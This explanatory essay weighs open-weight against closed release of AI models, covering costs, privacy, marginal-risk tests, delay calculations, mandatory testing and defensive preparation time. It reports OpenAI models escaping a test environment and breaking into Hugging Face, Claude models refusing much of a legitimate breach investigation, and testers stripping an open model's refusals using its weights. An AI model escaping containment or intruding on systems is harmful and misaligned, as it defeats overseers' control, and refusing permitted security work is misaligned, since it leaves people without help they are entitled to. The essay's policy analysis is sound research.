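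Alibaba has also been moving between open and closed releases. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the company was leaning towards closed releases, and Alibaba sold Qwen3.6 Plus only through an interface. Alibaba has since said it will publish the much larger Qwen3.8 Max, according to NDTV.

Companies are unlikely to stop publishing open models altogether in the next year or two without government action, because there are many publishers with many different motives. But losing even a few of them could have a large effect. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the Chinese publishers had all kept their models closed, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. Without the Chinese models, the lag would probably have been even longer before Amazon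 published Ergo on 1 December, because Muse Spark Open did considerably worse than Ergo on nearly every test Amazon ran.

If a developer stopped publishing its models, outsiders couldn't easily replace it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the open-source definition requires. People could keep fine-tuning the last published weights, but they would have to work out for themselves how to train a better model from scratch.

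Companies seem more likely to keep publishing models that fit on a personal device than larger ones. Small models cost far less to train, a company can distil them from a larger model it already owns, and they take few customers away from its best product. Alibaba published Qwen3.6 27B but kept Qwen3.6 Plus closed, and Meta began its return to openness with a model small enough to run on a gaming card. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) also promotes the larger model for home use, but running it there requires two Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each.

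## The case for releasing capable models openly

A government could stop open release even if every publisher wanted to continue. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations asked US policymakers in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and shared training data. They compared open-weight models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent the US from banning or restricting open-weight models on safety grounds.

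The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among the 32 signers. Google and Amazon signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signers. Anthropic never signed, but three days after the letter came out, it published its own position, writing that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but was worried about their misuse.

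Signing the letter required little commitment. OpenAI and Google did not promise to publish their best models, and the letter does not specify how dangerous a model must be to justify a limit. The signers concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Many of them, including Nvidia, would also make money from wider use of open models, as Shepard (2026) pointed out. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it has the opposite incentive. These incentives don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to look for evidence from people with no financial stake. Some of the most useful evidence comes from two congressional committees alarmed by the most popular open models.

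### Competition and price

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees' chairmen had reason to play down the models' usefulness, since they compare them to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove.

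Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, but it counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs, so all 25 could have cost as little as $125,000 in total.

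Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees say state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers survive heavy losses, so openness may be only part of the reason the models are cheap. If the subsidies ended, new models might cost more or stop coming, but existing ones would still be available at roughly the cost of running them.

Figures for the whole market are less reliable. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the House report. The Decoder puts the Chinese share at 44% for 2025 and the American share at 28%, down from more than 60% at the end of 2022. But a download counts the same whether a company builds its customer service on the model or a student deletes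 it the next day. The committees also point out the opposite problem, that spending figures can entirely miss heavy use by companies.

The signers and the committees both want more American open models but disagree about Chinese ones, and on those the Brookings Institution sides with the users. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese carmakers came to dominate elsewhere.

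It is harder to say how much of the competition depends on open weights, since closed developers also undercut one another. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, support openness but point out that publishers of open models usually don't see how people use them, and so lose feedback that closed developers use to improve theirs. They also found the economic benefits of openness largely undocumented. The House evidence fills part of this gap by showing large companies choosing open models for real work, but it doesn't show what they would have paid otherwise.

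### Control over data and refusals

For some users, control matters more than price. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company, where a government can demand it and a spy or rogue employee can steal it. If she runs a model on her own laptop, she can plan the protest without sending anything to a provider.

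Activists in Gladstein's programme have used AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. His essay is one advocate's account of his own programme and doesn't measure how much the tools helped. But the privacy argument doesn't depend on how much they helped, and it applies equally to a hospital or a bank. Brookings adds that a rescue drone needs its model on board because it can't wait for a distant server to answer and has to keep working when the connection drops.

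Open weights also give users control over which requests a model refuses. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, for every customer. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such decisions should reflect the views of the people they affect, and that anyone with the weights can choose differently.

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff first asked Claude models to help investigate a break-in to the company's systems by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. The Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened. Brookings presents this as a case for open weights, and it is a good one. However, a vetted-access scheme for security teams might have solved the same problem, and attackers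 can also use GLM-5.2 to get around refusals.

### Access that nobody can withdraw

People can lose access to a closed model, or never get it, through no fault of their own. Developers retire old models, which Kapoor and colleagues say has already undermined scientists' attempts to repeat earlier experiments. Gladstein notes that companies offering closed models usually require a credit card from a bank they trust, which shuts out billions of people, many of whom live under authoritarian governments. A government can also tell a company to stop serving a country.

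Open weights partly protect against this. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep using the version of Qwen it already has, but it wouldn't get later versions, and its model would fall well behind rivals within a year.

The other protection is the ability to switch models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen emphasise the six months as a sign of dependence. The rest of DoorDash's answer suggests that most of its uses of open models create little dependence.

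### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a closed model by asking it questions, but they can't look inside it, change it, or be sure it is the same model they tested last month. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that several kinds of research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its answers), security and safety require access to a model's weights.

Open weights also let researchers test how well safeguards hold up. The House report cites an assessment of Z.AI's newest open-weight model in which testers lowered its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. They needed the weights to do this. The result can help a regulator decide how much to rely on trained refusals, but it is awkward for supporters of openness because anyone else with the weights can attempt the same thing.

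The report also cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive subjects. In principle, a researcher could find this through the provider's interface, but with the weights they can rule out a filter on its servers as the cause, and others can repeat the test on exactly the same model.

Brookings goes further and argues that open systems can be the basis for more secure ones because anyone can examine them. This is partly a hope, since people can't read billions of weights the way they read source code. Kapoor and colleagues note that access makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it. Some questions also can't be answered from the weights alone. For example, a researcher needs to see the training data to find out whether a model exaggerates the biases in it.

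Closed developers could meet some of these needs by giving selected researchers access to their weights under contract, but the developers would then choose who could scrutinize their models.

### The marginal-risk test

None of these benefits would justify releasing a model that caused a catastrophe. Supporters answer that restrictions should be based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. An open model adds no risk by repeating Wikipedia's article on a dangerous virus, for example. Kapoor and colleagues, most of them academics but some from publishers of open models such as Meta and Hugging Face, turned this idea into a six-step procedure. They applied it to automated searches for software flaws and to faked sexual images of real people.

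| Step | Flaws in software | Faked sexual images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws automatically | People alter pictures of acquaintances or celebrities |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free search tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
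| 3. Describe existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, searches by defenders | Platforms remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of success by malicious users | Open models let non-experts target a specific person, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against it | Models help defenders too | Hard, because the software runs on a phone or laptop |
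| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and use them | Misuse of models already released will continue |

They judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The first judgment applies to the models of early 2024 and depends on the assumption in the table's last row. There is much newer evidence on what open models have added to cyberattacks since then.

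The second verdict shows that the test doesn't always favour release. Even there, Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against versions tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images, rather than banning image models in general, which had already spread too far. When the added risk is high, a government should act, and the fifth step helps it find out where action would work.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Some described a threat without checking how much of it already existed, and others ignored defences. These gaps explain why researchers kept failing to address one another's arguments. Kapoor and colleagues say their finding doesn't show that the risks were small.

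Both Kapoor and colleagues and the letter's signers place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues want stronger policies considered once research has shown that the added risk is significant, while the signers ask for demonstrated harm. Waiting for such evidence is sensible for most products because a government can withdraw a dangerous one. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so evidence of harm may come too late to prevent their release.

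The procedure's designers acknowledge other gaps. It gives no way to weigh added risk against benefits or against the downsides of not releasing a model, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. Z.AI, a model publisher, and Concordia AI, its partner in the framework by Tse and colleagues, similarly say that the benefits of openness don't by themselves determine whether a developer should release a particular frontier model.

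### When small additions become large

Bengio and colleagues object that a series of releases that each look harmless can add up to a serious risk. Suppose the chance of a grave attack is 1% a year, and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Each increase is small, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6% a year.

A supporter of open release can reply that blocking the tenth release would have lowered the chance only from 2.6% to 2.4%, because the other nine models would still be available. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is the right figure to use when deciding whether to allow one release.

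A government deciding on a rule for all ten releases should compare 2.6% with the figure without them, 1%. The procedure allows this, because Kapoor and colleagues say that the comparison can be with a hypothetical situation as well as the present one. Developers who apply the test to themselves, however, have an incentive to compare their model with the latest release. Two companies about to release similar models can also each say truthfully that stopping only one of them would make no difference.

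A better reply to the objection is that defences change as well. If software companies use the first nine models to fix their products, the tenth may add less than a tenth to the risk, or the total may even fall. This will be true of some threats but not others, because a patch can protect millions of computers within days but nobody can patch the human immune system.

### Who gains independence

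The most political argument for open weights is that a few companies shouldn't control a technology everyone depends on. The letter's signers warn of single points of failure, and Brookings warns of "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep newcomers out. Kapoor and colleagues also warn of monoculture, where everyone relies on the same product and a fault in it affects them all at once. Their example is Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that threatened a vast number of computers because so many used processors from the same makers.

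Open weights don't automatically prevent a monoculture. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. These derivatives do different jobs for different people, which is the variety Kapoor and colleagues hope for, but they are all built on Qwen. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to everything built on it.

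Hardware requirements make the argument harder to sustain. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 44 of Nvidia's best gaming cards, which would cost about $220,000, so an individual can't use such a model without relying on someone else. They can rent it from one of several hosting companies, which is better than having a single supplier, but the host can read what they write and will probably require a credit card. Renting therefore doesn't give Gladstein's dissident the privacy she needs, and Gladstein admits that the models she can run on a phone are too weak for the agents activists need.

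She still gains some independence if she can afford a gaming card. The card can run models about as good as the best of a year or so earlier, and models that good can help a great deal with planning, translation and programming.

Companies gain much more from open models. Airbnb can rent servers from several providers, move its models between them, and adapt the models without asking Alibaba. Universities and smaller companies with modest budgets can do the same. The letter's argument fits these organizations best, and most of its signers find their customers among them.

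States may gain the most, because they can afford the hardware and have the strongest reasons to fear being cut off. IANS reports that a Chinese military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no connection to the internet. Any army with a data centre could do the same with those weights. This benefits a small democracy that worries about relying on American companies. But a government that spies on its citizens can use the same weights as a dissident and run them on more powerful hardware. Whether open weights shift power towards citizens or towards the state therefore depends partly on how much a small model can do compared with a large one.

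Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. A country that runs Kimi K3 on Nvidia hardware no longer depends on a model developer's goodwill, but it still needs Nvidia to sell it more hardware and the US government to allow the sale. China itself is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the country had only 5% as much as the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which sees this as a reason for Beijing's support for open weights.

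## The case for restricting the release of dangerous models

Few people who want limits on open release want to ban open-weight models altogether. Even danielms, who wants governments to stop frontier AI development, doesn't think that requires banning open models (*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, 2026), though danielms works for a company that serves them. In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, but that would restrict models by country rather than by danger. Most advocates of restriction want rules for dangerous models from any country, and they favour one or more of three measures.

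A capability threshold would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They want governments to enforce limits on release with licences, fines or liability law when the stakes are high enough. China's Commerce Ministry has discussed options with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, up to a ban on public release of their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

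Mandatory testing would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Anthropic is the best-known supporter and wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework can't block deployment.

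The mildest measure is to release weights later or to fewer people. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose stricter conditions for more capable models and suggest that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users. They cite OpenAI as an example of voluntary delay. In July 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

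### Why a mistake is permanent

Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers could often find the flaws anyway, a patch usually fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to most users. Seger and colleagues argue that these conditions mostly don't hold for highly capable models. Developers understand the models too poorly to find the cause of many dangerous behaviours, so their fixes tend to be partial.

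Users also have less reason to install the fix. Someone who installs a software patch protects their own computer, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. A person who wants to misuse the model will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative because the balance differs between models and uses.

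A developer can withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. But a withdrawal also cuts off everyone who was using the model harmlessly, and supporters of open weights see the episode as an argument against restricting release. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, the technology site The Next Web reported.

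Rules written for closed models can fail to cover open-weight ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a proposed kill-switch requirement would in effect exempt open-weight models, because they can't have a kill switch.

### When waiting is worth it

The fact that release is permanent doesn't by itself justify waiting, or nobody would ever publish anything. Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either publish it now or spend six months testing it and publish only if the tests find no serious danger. Waiting is worth it if

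p × q × m × H > B × t

The left side is the expected harm the tests would prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost in the meantime. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Input | Illustrative value | Waiting stops being worth it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p: chance that the model is seriously dangerous | 2% | below 1.5% |
| q: chance that testing reveals the danger | 50% | below 37.5% |
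| m: share of the harm that withholding would prevent | 80% | below 60% |
| H: harm from publishing a dangerous model, minus its benefits | $100 billion | below $75 billion |
| B: benefit lost per month of waiting | $100 million | above $133 million |
| t: length of the wait | 6 months | above 8 months, if the extra time reveals nothing more |

With these values, waiting avoids $800 million of expected harm and costs $600 million in lost benefits. A modest change in any one input would make waiting the worse choice. A developer or regulator can probably estimate the lost benefits to within a factor of a few, but estimates of p and H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which would raise the cost of waiting.

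It matters a great deal that a release of weights is permanent. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over ten years, and the developer could recall the model after six months if it proved dangerous. Waiting would then avoid only a twentieth of the harm, or $40 million instead of $800 million, at the same cost, so the developer should publish now. This is why someone can reasonably accept a quick launch of a closed model but oppose a quick release of its weights.

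The argument doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, though. If six months of testing find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 2% to about 1%. Another six months of equally good testing would avoid about $400 million of expected harm and cost another $600 million, so the developer should publish the model. Anyone who wants a longer delay has to explain what the developer would learn from it.

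Competition can also reverse the answer. If another developer will publish an equally dangerous model in a year, withholding this one prevents only about a tenth of the harm, and the saving falls to $100 million. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months on average, so a developer acting alone will often be in this position. A rule that covered every developer would keep m high, which is why advocates turn to governments. It's uncertain whether such a rule could bind foreign companies.

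### Who has to wait

Withholding a model may not delay everyone equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes between well-resourced attackers, opportunistic attackers, and the many organisations that need to defend themselves. An intelligence agency might steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign substitute, while a small hospital has to wait for the release. In Commey's model, withholding gives well-resourced attackers an access advantage over defenders if they find substitutes faster.

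Commey compares four policies using invented values, including an average of about 1.05 years for attackers to find a substitute and about 1.43 years for defenders. In this comparison, the best policy gives selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control by the developer and then release with minimal restrictions. The order of the top two depends on the penalty assigned to being unable to recall the weights. If the head start stayed the same, reducing that penalty by a little over a quarter would put immediate release ahead.

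Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards came first in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control came first in 32%.

In the results, permanent control came out best in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38% when it was in the highest quarter. The case for keeping weights closed is therefore strongest for abilities that would let many unskilled people do serious harm and that those people couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker for abilities that mainly interest governments, which have other ways to get them.

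### What Anthropic wants

Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a statement on its website on 27 July 2026. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He wrote that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

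His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks this risk doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His secondary worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of this second kind of risk, because developers can't easily guard or monitor them and can't withdraw them.

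Amodei supports three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

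He wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, instead of deciding in advance. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month earlier, Amodei explains how testing might work. He compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. The regulator could consider only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that might speed up the other three.

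Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would check each developer's own risk assessment. To limit abuse of power, the framework offers options such as requiring the regulator to sue for penalties instead of imposing them directly.

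These limits exempt small developers, but they fit poorly with the aim of testing every sufficiently capable model. Z.AI's 2025 revenue of $105 million was far below the threshold, so the rules would have covered it only if it had spent more than $1 billion on research and development. The computing limit will also become outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today will take 5 × 10^24 next year and no longer be covered. Anthropic acknowledges this may happen and says a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Such a threshold would match the danger more closely, but a regulator would have to test a model to know whether the rules applied to it.

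### Brockman's warning

In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more immediate reason for concern. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Brockman explained in *The Defender's Window* that other companies had since published open-weight models whose hacking abilities were only a few months behind the frontier. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name it, but he linked to Z.AI's GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

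Brockman urged companies to use AI to find and fix their own security flaws quickly, and recommended several OpenAI products. He didn't call for a ban or a delay, but his warning helps the case for restriction because it describes how one company's open release can undo another's effort to limit access to vetted users. Whether GLM-5.3 and similar models have made attacks worse is a separate question.

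Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities before they broke into Hugging Face. This supports the claim that developers can't be trusted to recognise danger unaided. But it lowers the estimate of q, because if OpenAI's testers missed what its models could do, a few months of mandatory testing might miss it too. Waiting would then be worth less.

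### Would mandatory testing work as a ban?

Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), says Anthropic opposes a ban on open models but asks for restrictions on everything that makes good ones possible. He accepts that safety testing is important, but expects that a legal requirement could turn it into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. He also argues that vetting technologies in advance has tended to work badly and often lets foreign competitors build better products.

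Exempting smaller developers resolves much of the complaint about cost. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an outside evaluator. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the exemption a genuine attempt to meet the objection, but adds that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

The standard for passing is a bigger problem for open developers than the cost. Under Anthropic's framework, the regulator could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. A closed developer could pass by filtering requests and banning suspicious accounts, but an open developer with an equally capable model couldn't rely on either. In extreme cases the regulator could also order a developer to restrict a model already in use, but the developer couldn't comply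 once the weights were public. The same test could therefore block many open releases while allowing similar closed models.

So Masnick is right that testing could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Supporters can reply that the test would detect a real difference in risk, and that most open models would never come near the limit. That is a good reply if evaluators measure the added risk properly. A test of capability alone would be cruder because, as Commey notes, two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers can easily replace one but not the other.

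Masnick also asks why Amodei wants action against distillation, since a test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. But a US test catches only models that developers submit, and slowing distillation could delay dangerous models from developers who don't. Amodei's statement, however, justifies the measure mainly by competition with China. Mishcon de Reya fairly objects that an argument about which state should have a capability may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument.

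### The charge of self-interest

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture in AI safety rules. Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business when it declined to sign the open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Brookings similarly warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models.

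Some of Anthropic's conduct counts against a purely commercial explanation. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have helped his company most directly, and the testing he proposes would apply to Claude. But a rule that applies to everyone can still burden competitors more, so equal treatment doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

The argument also doesn't depend on Anthropic. Seger and colleagues, who mostly worked at universities and research institutes, made it in 2023, when they thought existing models probably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. A government that accepted their reasoning could still reject Anthropic's choice of thresholds and evaluators. It would have good reason to choose its own, since small changes to them could determine which companies may publish their models.

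### Closed models leak and fail too

The open letter, as quoted by Techdirt, argues that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The break-in at Hugging Face is the letter's best example. The models responsible were closed, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

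This is strong evidence against treating closed models as safe, and it supports Anthropic's demand that closed models face the same tests. It's weaker evidence for publishing dangerous weights, because OpenAI could stop running its models once it understood what had happened, whereas nobody could have stopped every copy of a publicly released model.

Theft is a harder objection to answer because stolen weights, like published ones, can't be recalled. Anthropic would require developers to protect their weights against outsiders and their own staff, but no protection is perfect. In the illustrative calculation, a 10% chance of theft would reduce the harm that waiting avoids from $800 million to $720 million, still more than the $600 million that waiting costs. A 25% chance would reduce it to $600 million, equal to the cost. Both figures assume that theft would do as much damage as open publication,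 but a spy agency that kept the weights to itself would probably do less.

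## The case that restriction only buys time to prepare

A company can keep a dangerous model private and protect it from theft, but it can't stop others from training an equally capable one later for less money. Some researchers therefore see limits on release as a way to gain time, and want governments to use that time to build defences. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees with advocates of restriction that capable models could help terrorists attack a power grid or release a disease, and that current defences couldn't reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of circulation for good.

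Toner's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. Frontier targets are the best models of the day, which only a few companies can afford to train, so a government can watch those companies. Fixed-capability targets are particular abilities, such as guiding a novice through making smallpox, which become cheaper to achieve every year. To contain one, a government would have to watch small firms and eventually private citizens. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

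Toner calls the time between when an ability appears in frontier models and when it spreads generally an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread a little, and she supports the existing practice of keeping new models private for months before open equivalents appear. Governments can also start preparing earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare is more fatalistic, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a Mythos-level model on everyone's desk.

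Delaying a model's release to allow time for preparation can help even when everyone already knows the model is dangerous, provided somebody uses the time, whereas a delay for testing helps only if the tests turn something up.

### What preparation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy addresses the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and addresses the other three.

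Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details, which they call avoidance. It can make success less likely by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files (defence). It can reduce the damage after a theft, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones (remedy). Remedies for attacks on infrastructure include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

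These measures don't require knowing which model the attacker used or where it came from, so they work equally well against open, stolen and foreign models. They also don't restrict harmless users, whereas removing a model's knowledge of viruses would hinder medical students as well as terrorists. But Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well any would work.

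### From Mythos to a gaming card

The buffer is the time between a closed model first showing an ability and people being able to run a model with that ability themselves. Anyone who can rent a server can do this once a developer publishes the weights of such a model. Everyone else has to wait until one fits on a personal device.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners access first. Z.AI then released the weights under a licence with almost no conditions,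 about 143 days after the Mythos announcement, and its own delay made up a tenth of that time.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, they take 160 GB, five times the memory of the best gaming card, so a model of similar ability would have to be smaller to fit on one. The last three rows of the table are projections.

| Event | Date | Months after Mythos |
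| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Z.AI publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Late August 2026 | 4.7 |
| Gaming card, if it trails the frontier by a year | April 2027 | 12 |
| Gaming card, if the densing law holds from GLM-5.3 | July to September 2027 | 15 to 18 |
| Gaming card, if it takes Toner's "couple of years" | Spring 2028 | 24 |

The one-year lag is the longest of Epoch AI's four estimates from 2025. The densing-law dates assume a model of 25 to 40 billion weights, and that the number of weights needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. Neither method has been fitted to data on hacking, and personal devices do worst at long tasks. But an expensive laptop might reach the same ability sooner. If someone compressed GLM-5.3 as heavily as the programmer antirez compressed DeepSeek's V4 Flash, it would take up about 91 GB and fit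 on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, though it would lose some of its ability.

For many attackers the August date matters more. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developer's prices. A criminal who rents a server doesn't need to wait for a better gaming card, although owning the hardware avoids leaving records with a hosting company.

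Whether the buffer for Mythos ended in August depends on which ability you mean. Finding known flaws is a narrower skill than completing a simulated attack from start to finish, and Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as "preparation time" for defenders, and found that it had shrunk to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this didn't show how soon open models would match Mythos's jump.

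### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain widely used software, to let them search their own code for flaws before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser. The update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the organisations had fixed.

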